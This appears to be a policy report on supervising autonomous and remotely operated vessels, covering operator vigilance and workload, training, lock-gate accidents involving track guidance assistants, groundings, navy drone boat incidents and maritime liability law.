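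On average, that left 5 minutes to act, but the slowest estimate for an emergency was 10 minutes, and nine of the 47 captains estimated 5 minutes. At 18 knots, a container ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in 5 minutes. The estimates come from memory and include the walk to the bridge. A remote operator already at a console wouldn't need that time, but may have been concentrating on another ship.

Designers can also choose how early the system alerts an operator. *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026) describes the settings for a remote operations simulator in Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme. The ship leaves full autonomy if another vessel is due to pass too close within the next 12 minutes. Ahead of the ship, "too close" means within about 0.7 nautical miles.

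| Measured, recalled or assumed time | Duration | Distance at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter window in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues | 20 seconds | 0.1 km |
| Longer window in the same experiment | 60 seconds | 0.4 km |
| Average emergency response, according to captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues | 2.9 minutes | 1.1 km |
| Average time available in those captains' most stressful calls | 8.1 minutes | 3.0 km |
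| Slowest emergency response in the survey | 10 minutes | 3.7 km |
| Warning time before a close approach, as set by Kato | 12 minutes | 4.4 km |

Twelve minutes would have been enough for every captain in the survey. But a system that looks that far ahead will also raise many alerts about ships that would have turned away anyway, especially in heavy traffic. Kato's scenario excluded Japan's ports and the busy waters with special traffic rules, and it assumed daylight, light winds and at least 10 nautical miles of visibility. An early warning about traffic also doesn't help an operator whose ship suddenly loses power.

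Administrations should therefore require each applicant to state a figure for "ample time" for each phase of the voyage, and to show that slow operators can meet it as well as average ones. A single worldwide figure would be too short for some situations and impossible in others.

### Why supervisors lose track

Much of what researchers know about supervising automation comes from aviation and laboratory work. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) reviews this research and adds an experiment on ships.

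The oldest finding is that vigilance falls over time. In 1950 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock and note each time it skipped a second, and their performance dropped sharply after 30 minutes. The Norwegian experiment found only minor effects after 30 minutes of monitoring. This is encouraging, but Mackworth's participants began to fail at about that point, and a watch at sea usually lasts several hours.

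Over-reliance means trusting a system so much that one stops checking it. Arholm describes a flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants learned not to trust a decision aid completely. They still made errors by following it, and did worse overall than people without the aid. In another experiment, by Riley, pilots were more prone to over-reliance than students, even though the task had nothing to do with flying. Other laboratory work found that people are less likely to notice failures when automation is more reliable, so better navigation software could make its human supervisors worse at noticing when it fails.

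Arholm reports a 2018 maritime experiment by Pazouki and colleagues, with 12 participants, in which the automation failed without an alarm. All but one of the participants without specific training missed the failure. The sample is tiny, but a silent failure is the hardest case for any override because the operator gets no signal to use it.

The evidence is weakest for skill loss. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) describes a study by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) of captains and mates on Norwegian ships. They feared losing their skills and becoming too dependent on the technology, though they did not object to the technology itself. These are opinions. Measuring skill loss would require testing the same officers before and after years on automated ships.

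The code may add to the problem by letting administrations count experience in a remote operations centre as equivalent to service at sea when a remote operator renews a certificate. An operator could remain formally qualified for years without handling a ship from its own bridge.

Alarms are supposed to bring the supervisor's attention back, but in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, only 18 of 37 captains found the bridge alarms and messages effective during their most stressful call, and 11 found them ineffective. Twenty-seven found the junior officer's handover effective. The operator of a crewless ship has no junior officer to explain the situation and must rely on the equipment, at least at first.

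The survey measured how useful the alarms were but didn't count them, so it doesn't prove that captains had too many. IMO still treats overload as a risk. Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert, and there should be as few high-priority alerts as possible. Each alert should also help the operator understand the consequences and decide what to do.

Finally, an operator ashore can't feel the ship roll or hear the engine's sound change. Seafarers call what they learn from these cues "ship sense". *Proposed Competency Requirements and Training Curriculum for RO* (Kondo, 2026) proposes that remote operators learn to read weather and sea data on a screen, picture the effect on the ship, and allow for delays in the connection.

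Replacing ship sense with more data is difficult. According to Arholm, six bridge officers interviewed in 2014 listed 165 pieces of information that an operator ashore would need, and displaying them all could overwhelm the operator. Another team copied a ship's bridge ashore and found this ineffective. Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues (2023) noted in *Analysis of the Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operators in an Emergency* that it was still unclear which information is crucial for controlling a ship remotely. How much worse people perform without feeling the ship's motion and hearing its sounds is still largely a guess.

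### One operator, several ships

Remote operation saves the most money if one person can look after several ships. MUNIN, an early European research project on crewless ships, suggested six ships per operator. The operator would actively monitor each ship in turn for five minutes, then passively watch all six for 30 minutes. The project's final report did not explain how the project had chosen or tested this routine, and marked the results as inconclusive.

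In 2019, Arholm tested how the number of vessels affects the people supervising them, using 13 participants in the first version of a control centre at the Dutch institute MARIN. Each participant supervised one, three or six vessels through four scenarios, three of which included a staged incident. Those with three or six vessels reported less awareness and a higher workload than those with one. The groups were small and the display was unfinished, so the results suggest a problem but don't reliably show its size. The later Norwegian experiment found that performance itself suffered with three vessels.

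*Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026) describes an experiment meant to observe a captain's attention directly. The captain monitors four vessels at once, using replayed navigation data, pictures and sound, while an eye tracker records where the captain looks and sensors record heart activity and body movement.

Companies have begun to supervise several ships at once from shore. According to Workboat365, the Norwegian centre that monitors the *Yara Birkeland* received approval for one vessel in July 2025 and for two per operator in October, before the three-vessel trial began in February 2026. This step-by-step approach is sensible. But the person ashore does the engineer's job, and bridge teams on all three ships still navigate, so the trial can't show that one person could steer three ships out of trouble.

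When one operator supervises several ships, the danger is that two will need help at once. Suppose each ship needs help once a day, at a random time, for 10 minutes. With three ships, two of these periods will overlap about once every 24 days. With six ships, this will happen about once every five days, because there are 15 possible pairs of ships instead of three. Overlaps could be much more frequent in practice, since a storm or network fault can affect all the ships at once.

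IMO's manning rules address how many ships one operator may have only indirectly. They set no limit, but they require enough people to respond effectively to emergencies and avoid fatigue. A centre that operates several ships needs a separate safe manning document for each, and its plan for dividing watches among them should show whether it counts the same operator for more than one ship. Under the alert rules, an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm.

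Until there is better evidence, administrations should start with one navigating operator per ship and relax this only after tests that include simultaneous emergencies. The rule can be looser for engine monitoring, because a person on the bridge can often keep the ship safe while the operator ashore deals with another vessel.

### Can displays, decision support and extra staff close the gap?

Many researchers reply that these are design problems, and that an operator ashore can do the job with a clearer display, good advice and a colleague. The experiments partly support them.

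Decision support helped in the Norwegian experiment, but Arholm, drawing on the work of the engineer Mica Endsley, points out a weakness. People with automated advice make better decisions than people without it when the advice is right, but worse ones when it is wrong. If the navigation system overlooks a fishing boat, a decision aid that uses the same cameras will probably overlook it too, and both systems will indicate to the operator that all is well.

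*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that operators remain able to check the system's performance independently. They might do this with a separate radar picture that the navigation software has not processed. This may reduce over-reliance on the system, but it also gives operators more to look at, so designers need a different solution for overload.

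The evidence for adding staff is stronger. *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System* reports that chief officers in a simulated passage through the Dover Strait reacted significantly faster and performed better when a lookout stood beside them. MARIN linked several simulators for a naval trial in which crews had specialised workstations and technical support from a remote team. The crews performed better on the mission, and both their own reports and physiological measurements showed a lower workload. The trial introduced the workstations and the remote support together, so it is hard to tell which made the difference.

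The Japanese programme's model has two remote operators. One watches the traffic, reports dangers and steers on instruction. The other decides when and how to avoid a collision. People on board can override both operators, who can in turn override the software.

Owners have more reason to resist extra staffing than any other remedy, because two people ashore for every ship would cancel much of the saving from taking people off the bridge. An administration should be wary if an applicant uses tests with a two-person team to justify a control centre where operators work alone.

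A better display won't help an operator who is afraid to use the override. In Ocean Autonomy's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations*, NTNU researchers Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, who also worked on the supervision experiment, ask whether penalties for taking control could influence critical safety decisions. The risk is plausible wherever a company or its supplier treats each intervention as a failure of the product. Companies should record interventions to learn from them, and should not punish an operator who took over in good faith and turned out to be wrong.

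### Who is qualified to take over?

Remote operators need STCW-level qualifications and training in remote operations, and must demonstrate that they can do the work. The code currently leaves the content of the remote operations training to each administration. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* notes that, for now, STCW's training and watchkeeping standards "may be considered" for jobs in a remote operations centre, which falls well short of a common syllabus.

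Some countries are writing their own training standards for remote operators. The UK government's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* lists skills separately for operators and managers. Operators must be able to monitor the connection with the vessel and explain what they would do if they or a colleague became unfit to keep watch. They can demonstrate their knowledge of connections through approved courses, simulator training, practical training or an examination. In Japan, Kondo has proposed a curriculum based on how a remote operator's work differs from a seafarer's.

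It is less clear whether a remote operator needs years at sea. Kato had 16 deck officers work in pairs in the remote operations simulator, first to avoid collisions and then to handle a ship despite communication delays. Afterwards the officers rated a list of skills and considered every one necessary. Kato concludes that both members of a pair need experience at sea, and that the decision-maker may need more than five years of it.

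However, all 16 participants held officers' certificates, and ten were captains or pilots, so they were rating the value of their own experience. Nobody without sea experience took part. Gamers did as well as navigators in the Norwegian experiment, but it tested only two short interventions and doesn't show that a gamer could take charge of a cargo ship overnight.

*The Use of Simulators for the Emergency Response Training* offers some evidence that experience helps. Nine operators of dynamic positioning systems, which hold a vessel in place with its thrusters, carried out four simulated tasks with a checklist. Both their ship-handling experience and their earlier training influenced how well they did.

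Requiring sea experience is the right default for now, because an overly strict rule is easier to relax than an accident is to undo. But experience will not prevent over-reliance on automation if ships' officers behave like the pilots in Riley's experiment. Experienced captains also need practice with automation that fails without alerting them.

Training should end with a demanding test. The 2025 review of decision support argues that operators should prove their competence, not just complete a course. It recommends exercises with poor sensor data, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers. Operators are most likely to need to override the automation in these conditions.

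### Making the tests more realistic

Simulators let researchers repeat dangerous situations safely, but participants know that something is about to go wrong, whereas a real operator might go months without a serious failure. The sessions are also short, the groups are small and a collision hurts nobody. Some of these conditions probably make people perform better than they would at work. However, many participants are using the equipment for the first time, which may make them perform worse.

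Researchers have begun to stage more complicated emergencies. In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) combined a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost connection on a crewless river ferry. The exercise involved a simulated remote operator, simulated passengers and professional rescuers. It is more like a difficult real emergency than a test with a single collision course, because the operator must decide what to neglect.

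The next step is to test operators during ordinary shifts. A centre could show a simulated fault without warning in the third hour of a night watch, while the crew on board keeps control of the real ship. The test would measure whether the operator noticed the fault, understood it and chose a safe response, and how long each took, whereas a presence check like the one on the Rhine would show only whether the operator was awake. The code already calls for joint emergency drills between crews and remote operators, so administrations could add unannounced ones while crews are still on board to help if a drill goes wrong.

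## What happened when automation failed on the water?

The best-documented accidents involved ordinary automatic steering with people on board. In most of them, the equipment kept steering as designed, while the people who should have noticed the danger missed or misunderstood it. Two such accidents, at locks on the Rhine and the Moselle, led to binding rules for barges.

### How a track guidance assistant steers

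A track guidance assistant (TGAIN) keeps a barge on a preset line. It uses sensors for the vessel's position, heading and rate of turn, and corrects any deviation with the rudder. Some models also control the engine.

Barges first sailed with track guidance assistants in 2013, and by July 2024 about 10% of the vessels on the Rhine had one, according to CESNI's *Track Guidance Assistant for Inland Navigation* (2025), a leaflet for crews and training schools. The device is meant to save fuel and free the boatmaster to watch the river. It is not designed to avoid collisions, although some models can warn of them.

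The preset line takes no account of other vessels. *Navigationshilfen in der Binnenschifffahrt*, a leaflet from Germany's federal waterways administration (WSV), tells boatmasters that they must step in when they meet or overtake another vessel, by choosing how far to one side of the line to sail. A device that only follows a line will also keep following it when a lock gate ahead is closed.

The barge can also leave its line. CESNI lists strong wind, currents and brief losses of satellite positioning, for example under bridges, as possible reasons. Incorrect data about the vessel may also be the cause. But CESNI considers over-reliance on the device the biggest risk, and reminds boatmasters that it is not meant to free them to make coffee or watch a television series.

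The leaflet recommends keeping the first 600 metres ahead free of obstacles. At 18 km/h a barge covers that distance in two minutes, so even a short absence from the wheelhouse can be too long.

### The accidents at Iffezheim and Müden

On 11 November 2023, at about 2 p.m., the Dutch cargo vessel *La Primavera* was heading down the Rhine with 2,360 tonnes of cargo when it hit a closed upper gate of the Iffezheim lock without braking. Visibility was good. WSV's *24 Wasserstraßen und Schifffahrt* (2024) reports that every attempt to warn the vessel by radio, loudspeaker, megaphone or hand signals failed. The lock staff could see the danger but had no way to stop the vessel.

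The bow broke through the gate and stuck there. The shift leader immediately flooded the chamber to equalise the pressure on the gate so the barge could back out. Another cargo vessel was in the chamber. Nobody was hurt, but the accident could have been much worse, since the water level in this lock can drop by up to 12.5 metres.

Police found that the woman at the helm was drunk. She was not the captain, and the route was "dead straight", a spokesman said in DW's *Germany* (2023). A shipping court gave her five months' probation (Meyer, 2024, *Coxswain crashes into lock gate with a blood alcohol level of 1.13*). Her blood alcohol level of 1.13 per mille was more than twice the 0.5 limit the CCNR has set for the remote operators of the barge *Progres*.

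The Iffezheim lock has two chambers, so traffic could continue through the undamaged one, with delays. The damaged gate weighed 80 tonnes and had no spare. Workers had to cut it up with torches while a company some 600 kilometres away built a new one, which arrived in November 2024. The police first put the damage at about €1.5 million, and the waterways administration later estimated more than €3 million. The total came to around €5 million, according to *New lock gate after accident caused by drunk helmswoman* (Meyer, 2024).

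The second accident happened on 8 December 2024. The *Regina-K* was carrying about 1,500 tonnes of scrap up the Moselle to Luxembourg when it hit the closed lower gate at Müden, also without braking. It tore both leaves of the gate from their anchorages and damaged the concrete. Again, nobody was hurt.

The public prosecutor in Koblenz announced the first findings in February 2025. The barge was moving at about 12.2 km/h on autopilot, apparently with nobody attending to it. Its engines and controls appeared to work, and there was no evidence that the captain had consumed alcohol or drugs. According to The Maritime Executive's *Inland Cargo Ship that Destroyed Moselle Lock was on Autopilot* (2025), the prosecutor was still investigating why the captain had not intervened.

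Müden has only one chamber, so the accident cut off the Moselle and the Saar from the Rhine and trapped 72 vessels. According to WSV's *25 Wasserstraßen und Schifffahrt* (2025), the administration used divers and a crane to lower heavy beams into the lock in place of the missing gate, then remove them again for each vessel to leave. Each passage took four to six hours instead of the usual 20 to 30 minutes. The last trapped vessel left on 30 December.

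The lock reopened after 55 days, about two months earlier than first expected, partly because a depot in Trier had a suitable spare gate. The damage again came to about €5 million.

### How much did the device contribute?

The CCNR has described the device's role in three different ways. CCNR's *Use of TGAIN* (2026), a press release from May, says only that the device "played a role" in both accidents. A June press release calls it "a contributory factor". The German text of the resolution adopted the same day, in *Frühjahrssitzung 2026 Angenommene Beschlüsse* (2026) by the ZKR (the CCNR's German abbreviation), calls the device's role decisive.

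None of these documents explains what the device did. The prosecutor's findings on Müden provide part of the explanation. For Iffezheim, neither the police statements in DW's report nor the waterways administration's account mentions automatic steering.

The device could still have contributed without malfunctioning. An unsteered barge tends to wander, and may run into the bank or alarm its crew before it reaches a lock. Automatic steering removes this warning and can hold the barge on course for the gate. It may also mislead the lock staff, because a barge on a steady course looks like one with an attentive boatmaster.

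The numbers weakly support the CCNR's view. If the device made no difference, a tenth of vessels had one, and the two accidents were a random sample, the chance that both barges would have one is about 1%. But the CCNR picked these accidents because of the device. Vessels with modern equipment may also sail more hours and pass more locks.

### The rules since June 2026

The CCNR responded with a temporary addition to the Rhine traffic rules, in force from 1 June 2026 to 31 December 2027. It applies to vessels and convoys with a TGAIN on board:

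- The boatmaster must be in the wheelhouse whenever the device is on. At least every five minutes, the boatmaster must confirm this through an awareness monitoring system with an audible alarm.
- The boatmaster must switch the device off in good time before the forebay, the waiting area in front of a lock. It can go back on only after the vessel has left the forebay on the other side.
- Only someone with a boatmaster's certificate may use the device, although other crew members may practise under direct supervision. In poor visibility and on especially risky stretches, the user also needs the usual special authorisations.
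- The boatmaster must check regularly that the device is working properly.
- The vessel must record when the device was on, any manual changes to the track and the commands entered. It must keep these data for four days so that the authorities can ask for them, and may not use the device without recording them.

In June the CCNR adopted permanent rules, which take effect on 1 January 2028. They keep the requirements on presence, certificates and locks, and add several on the equipment. The device must comply with the technical standard ES-TRIN 2027/1, which includes alarms for malfunctions. The data entered must match the actual vessel or convoy, and only one device may run at a time. The boatmaster must have been sufficiently instructed in the model on board. CESNI notes that crews usually get too little training in new navigation equipment, which leads to mistakes in critical situations.

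The permanent traffic rule doesn't require recording, so from 2028 any duty to record will have to come from the technical standard or another provision. Dropping that duty would be a mistake, because the records can show whether a boatmaster was using the device and when they last changed anything.

The rules will affect more and more vessels. The CCNR now estimates that 15% to 20% have the device, up from 10% in 2024.

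### Would these rules have prevented the accidents?

The rules fit the Müden accident better than the one at Iffezheim, but neither accident shows that they would be enough.

The captain at Müden already had a duty to monitor the autopilot and be able to intervene, so the duty to be in the wheelhouse adds little by itself. The regular confirmation and the recorded data are new. The confirmation should help others on board notice an empty wheelhouse, and the data should make misuse easier to prove.

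But at the speed of the *Regina-K*, a barge travels about a kilometre in the five minutes between confirmations. If the boatmaster pressed the button 900 metres before a lock and then fell asleep, the barge would reach the gate before the next confirmation was due. If the boatmaster had left the wheelhouse earlier, the alarm would prevent a collision only if someone else on board heard it, reached the controls and stopped the vessel in time.

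The duty to switch the device off before a lock has a similar weakness, because it depends on the boatmaster's attention. A boatmaster who is asleep or in the galley will not switch it off. The rule is more useful when the boatmaster is in the wheelhouse but distracted, because it establishes a routine of taking the helm well before the gate.

An automatic warning before every lock would close this gap better. The electronic chart shows where each lock is, so the device could sound an alarm at a set distance and alert the rest of the crew if the boatmaster did not take over. This wouldn't need cameras or AI. If the device only turned itself off, the barge would keep moving towards the gate with nobody steering.

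A new CESNI working group is developing a test standard for the device in 2026 and will also assess whether ES-TRIN needs further requirements for detecting collision risks, according to its mandate (CESNI, 2026). The group should treat a closed lock gate as one of those risks.

At Iffezheim a woman was at the helm, but a presence check can't establish whether the person steering is sober, because a drunk boatmaster may still press a button every five minutes. If she was too drunk to do that, the alarm might have brought the captain to the wheelhouse. Under the new rules the boatmaster on duty would have to be in the wheelhouse anyway, but it is unclear from the police account whether she was the boatmaster on duty.

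The malfunction alarms in the new technical standard would probably have made no difference in either case, because there is no public evidence that the automatic steering malfunctioned. They are worth having for other accidents, such as when the device loses its position under a bridge.

Müden is also on the Moselle, where the CCNR's traffic rules do not apply. The Moselle Commission would have to adopt matching rules.

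A stronger lock could provide protection that doesn't depend on the crew. Rhineland-Palatinate's transport minister, Schmitt (2025), read out a statement from the waterways authority in *Sitzung des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Verkehr am 16. Januar 2025*. The authority said that locks have impact protection in front of the gates, but only against vessels already inside the chamber. It had no plans for barriers outside, considered a collision from there extremely unlikely and knew of no comparable case.

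That was 14 months after *La Primavera* hit a gate from outside the chamber at one of the authority's own locks. The authority may have meant only the Moselle, or only gates at the downstream end, but either way it underestimated the risk. Barriers at every lock could still be a poor use of money if a warning on board could protect the gates more cheaply. The case for barriers is strongest at single-chamber locks, where one accident can close a whole river.

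### Two groundings at sea

In June 1995, automation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed for more than a day without anyone noticing. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. About an hour after departure, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed without allowing for wind and current.

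The autopilot used these estimates as if they were real positions and kept correcting the ship's course to match them. More than 30 hours later, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Any officer of the watch could have taken over at any time, but none did because the displays looked normal. The GPS receiver indicated the change with a brief alarm and small letters on its screen. The officers checked the ship's position with the same receiver instead of comparing it with a separate radio navigation system that was working. Near the end, there were several visible signs of trouble. The second officer didn't see a buoy that should have been there, but told the master that he had.

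The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the grounding to the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. It also cited the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. Someone was on the bridge the whole time, so simply requiring a person to be there would not have prevented the grounding.

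In the second case the crew noticed the danger but misunderstood why the ship would not turn. HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy ship, was surveying a reef off the Samoan island of Upolu on 5 October 2024. The crew tried to turn away from the land, but the ship did not respond because the autopilot was still on and was holding its heading. The crew believed the thruster controls had failed. The *Manawanui* ran onto the reef, caught fire and sank the next day. All 75 people on board survived.

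The bridge crew could have regained control by switching off the autopilot. The navy's Court of Inquiry found that the direct cause was a series of human errors, and that the crew should have followed the standard procedure for a thruster failure and checked whether the ship was under manual control. It also found deficiencies in training, qualifications and planning for the survey. The navy left disciplining individuals to a separate process.

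An override that meets the MASS Code's requirements still won't help a crew who believe the automation is already off, so the display showing who or what has control needs to be as prominent as the override. It would be better still if moving the manual controls disconnected the autopilot or set off an alarm.

Investigators also have to consider faults in the connection between the autopilot and the rudder. In an expert report on another accident, Wirz (2022) describes how a ship's pilot recommended switching from manual steering to autopilot after a turn. A few seconds later the rudder swung from the centre to 27 degrees starboard, then returned to roughly neutral. The crew's account matched data from the ship's voyage data recorder, or black box. The timing suggests that switching to autopilot triggered the swing, but does not prove that the autopilot was at fault.

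Finding such a fault can require detailed electrical work. *Untersuchungsbericht 405/20*, a German marine accident report, covers the wiring and relays between an autopilot and the steering gear, the crew's actions, and emergency steering. If the ship had been uncrewed, its remote operator would have needed a warning that the rudder had moved without an order, and a way to steer that bypassed the faulty connection.

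### The navy's drone boats

The accidents involving vessels most like those the MASS Code is meant for happened during US Navy trials of small uncrewed boats. Reuters reported on two of these accidents in August 2025.

During a test off California in July, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. The two boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

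A few weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing another BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water, but the captain was rescued. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software.

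It is unclear from the Reuters account whether anyone could have stopped the second boat in time. Officials were present, but a fast boat can cover the remaining distance while they are still working on the first problem. Reuters relied on videos and people familiar with the programme, which are much weaker evidence than an accident report with recorded data. Reuters also did not report any official inquiry that assigned responsibility to the navy, the boatbuilders or the software suppliers.

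Even so, the trials suggest two precautions. When one autonomous vessel stops unexpectedly, others nearby should slow down or keep clear until someone knows why. A vessel under tow should have its engine physically disconnected or locked so that an unintended software command cannot start it. The MASS Code's safeguard for people working on machinery should also protect towing crews.

### What so few cases can show

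None of these accidents involved a commercial cargo vessel navigating autonomously or controlled from shore. The barges and the two ships that ran aground had ordinary automation and people on board. The *Royal Majesty* was a passenger ship, and the other sea cases with named vessels or manufacturers were naval, so the MASS Code would not have covered them.

The older cases are still useful because they show how people behave around automation when they are not expecting a test. The *Royal Majesty* is a real example of the kind of silent failure that Pazouki and colleagues staged. The *Manawanui* shows that a crew can respond quickly to the wrong fault, a problem that experiments on response times can easily overlook.

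But the cases can't show how often automation leads to accidents, or whether it prevents more than it causes. Nobody reports the accidents it prevents, such as when a boatmaster avoids hitting a lock gate because a track guidance assistant left them free to look ahead. Investigators also don't see the many trips on which a boatmaster left the wheelhouse for a few minutes and came back in time.

A lack of accidents with remotely operated cargo vessels would not prove much yet either. Seafar's vessels have operated for more than 25,000 hours. If they had no serious accidents in that time, we could conclude only that the true rate is probably below one in about 8,300 hours, using a common statistical rule (divide three by the number of hours). A barge that sails 14 hours a day for 300 days a year sails about 8,300 hours in two years.

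Lock accidents are even harder to measure. About 25,000 inland cargo vessels pass through Iffezheim every year, and the police there knew of no earlier case in which a vessel had rammed the lock without braking. To show with the same confidence that remotely operated barges do this less than once in 25,000 passages, companies would need about 75,000 passages without such an accident, equal to three years of Iffezheim's entire cargo traffic.

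Regulators therefore can't wait for accident statistics and need to learn as much as possible from each failure. This is hard on inland waterways. The EU directive on accident investigations at sea excludes inland vessels on inland waterways, so it doesn't oblige member states to hold an independent safety investigation into an accident like the one at Müden. A prosecutor can obtain a lot of evidence, but has to find out whether someone committed an offence, and may never establish whether the device should have warned the crew about the lock.

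At sea, IMO's rules require a safety investigation after a very serious accident, such as one involving a death or the total loss of a ship. States can investigate near misses but don't have to, so there may be no public record if an autonomous ship comes close to a ferry before its operator takes over.

The CCNR's pilot projects already collect some of the missing information. Every six months, the operator of the *Progres* must report failures of the remote control system, transmission delays, incidents and accidents. The report must also include the number of times the boatmaster took control from the operator ashore, the circumstances, and any automatic shutdown of the remote centre. Belgium checks the reports for completeness and quality and sends them to the CCNR's secretariat, which distributes them to the Rhine states.

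The recommendation for the *Progres* does not require anyone to publish these reports. The CCNR should publish at least the number of takeovers, the hours of remote operation and the reason for each takeover, without naming the people involved. Companies may worry that rivals or journalists will use the figures against them, and some might report fewer incidents. Combining the results of all the pilot projects in a common format would reduce that risk and still let other authorities learn from failures before a serious accident happens.

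## Who pays for the damage?

The shipowner usually pays first, whether a person or an automated system was steering. For most accidents, the claimant has to show that the owner, or someone the owner is legally responsible for, was at fault. The owner can then limit its total liability to a sum based on the vessel's size. The MASS Code does not change these rules because it covers how ships function and does not address liability, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's summary, *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026).

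### Collisions

Most shipping nations apply the Collision Convention of 1910, under which each owner pays in proportion to their ship's fault. If only one ship was at fault, its owner pays for all the damage. If nobody was at fault, or nobody can establish the cause, each side bears its own losses. A Geneva convention of 1960 has similar rules for inland vessels.

Suppose an automated container ship collides with a ferry. The collision causes damage of 12 million special drawing rights (SDR) to the ferry and 2 million to the container ship. Liability treaties state amounts in SDR, a unit that the International Monetary Fund values against a basket of currencies. A court assigns 70% of the fault to the container ship and 30% to the ferry. The container ship's owner therefore owes 70% of the ferry's damage, or 8.4 million SDR, and the ferry's owner owes 30% of the container ship's damage, or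 0.6 million. After subtracting the smaller debt from the larger, the container ship's owner owes 7.8 million SDR.

If both ships were at fault, injured passengers can claim full compensation from either owner, and the owners then divide the cost between themselves.

The collision conventions don't apply when a ship hits a lock, bridge or quay. The authority that owns the structure has to rely on national law, which usually also requires fault. At many British harbours, however, an 1847 act can make a shipowner liable for damage to docks and piers even without negligence.

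People with cargo on the container ship have a contract with the carrier. The Hague-Visby Rules, which govern much of the world's sea carriage, excuse a carrier if the master, crew, pilot or its other servants make a mistake in navigating the ship, but they don't mention software. An owner who blames the navigation system to escape the ferry's claim could therefore lose this defence against the cargo claims, and would then have to show that a careful carrier could not have discovered the defect.

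### What fault means when software chose the course

Software can't be negligent in law, so a court has to find a person or company whose carelessness contributed to the collision.

The person most likely to be at fault is whoever was supervising. If the officer of the watch or the remote operator had time to see the ferry and did nothing, the owner is liable, as for any other crew mistake. The MASS Code strengthens the claimant's argument because, under it, people should always be able and prepared to take over. The owner might reply that nobody could have reacted well in 20 seconds with three ships to watch. But the owner, or a firm working for the owner, probably decided to give one person three ships.

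Courts are more familiar with maintenance failures. An owner who leaves salt on the cameras or puts off a safety update is at fault, just as one who neglects a steering pump is. An owner may also be at fault for choosing an unsuitable system, such as one that nobody had tested around small ferries, or for sending the ship outside its operational envelope.

The hardest case is an accident in which everyone on the ship's side did their job. For example, a container ship's automated system may have passed its tests and the ship may have been within its operating limits, but the software turned it towards a ferry when it was too late for anyone to prevent a collision. The software's maker may have been careless, but a shipowner is not normally liable for the mistakes of a reputable independent supplier. The ferry's owner could then recover nothing from the container ship's owner, even if the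 ferry did nothing wrong.

Such cases will probably be rare, because judges have long been sceptical of owners who blame their equipment. In an English case of 1892, the *Merchant Prince* hit an anchored ship after its steering gear jammed, and the court held the owners liable because they couldn't show that the accident was unavoidable. A court could likewise expect owners to show that a wrong turn by software was unavoidable. However, the 1910 convention abolished formal presumptions of fault, so a claimant still needs some evidence of carelessness.

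### Pollution and wrecks

Claimants normally don't have to prove fault for pollution or the removal of a wreck, so it makes little difference whether an officer or a computer caused the accident. Separate treaties make the shipowner liable for spills of oil cargo, spills of fuel oil and the cost of removing wrecks, with a few exceptions such as war and extraordinary natural events. Owners of larger ships must carry insurance for these liabilities, and claimants can sue the insurer directly.

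Automation does affect some details of liability. An owner is not liable if a third party caused the damage deliberately and was its only cause. This exception might cover an intruder who steered a tanker aground over the internet, but the owner would have trouble proving that the intruder was the only cause if poor cyber protection had let them in.

The Bunkers Convention of 2001, which covers pollution from ships' fuel oil, includes a ship's manager and operator in its definition of "shipowner", so a firm that runs a remote operations centre might be liable alongside the registered owner, even if it was not at fault. The Wreck Removal Convention of 2007 counts a ship as a wreck if it is likely to sink or run aground and nobody is taking effective measures to help it. A crewless ship that has lost its connection and is drifting towards the coast could therefore legally be a wreck while still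 afloat.

A spill caused by software with no human involved would probably still count as pollution under UNCLOS, though Friedman sees a possible gap because the convention defines pollution as something humans introduce into the sea. The definition includes indirect introduction, and people still decide to send the ship out with oil on board. The compensation treaties also don't depend on this definition.

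The liability treaties have a bigger gap that is unrelated to automation. Eleven states, the P&I clubs and three other organisations told IMO's Legal Committee in January 2026 that the treaties do not properly cover some new fuels (IMO, 2026). The Bunkers Convention covers only mineral oil. The HNS Convention, a treaty on hazardous and noxious substances, will cover ammonia, hydrogen and methanol as cargo, but not as the ship's own fuel. If an automated ship leaked ammonia from its fuel tank, claimants would have to rely on national law, as they would with a conventional ship.

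The HNS Convention isn't in force yet. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified it together in April 2026, bringing the number of ratifying states to the required 12. It can take effect on 30 November 2027 at the earliest, if those 12 states receive enough hazardous cargo, according to Bureau Veritas' *IMO Legal Committee 113th (LEG 113) Summary Report* (2026).

### How large is the cap?

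Limitation of liability lets a shipowner cap the total compensation for one accident, even when the owner was at fault and the damage exceeded the cap. The usual justification is that nobody could afford to run or insure ships if a single mistake could lead to unlimited claims.

For sea-going ships, most large shipping states apply a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims. IMO's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)* gives the limits in force since June 2015. For property claims, the cap is 1.51 million SDR for ships of up to 2,000 tons. Each ton from 2,001 to 30,000 adds 604 SDR, and the rates per ton are lower above that.

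If the container ship in the collision measures 10,000 tons, its cap for property claims is:

1,510,000 + (8,000 × 604) = 6,342,000 SDR

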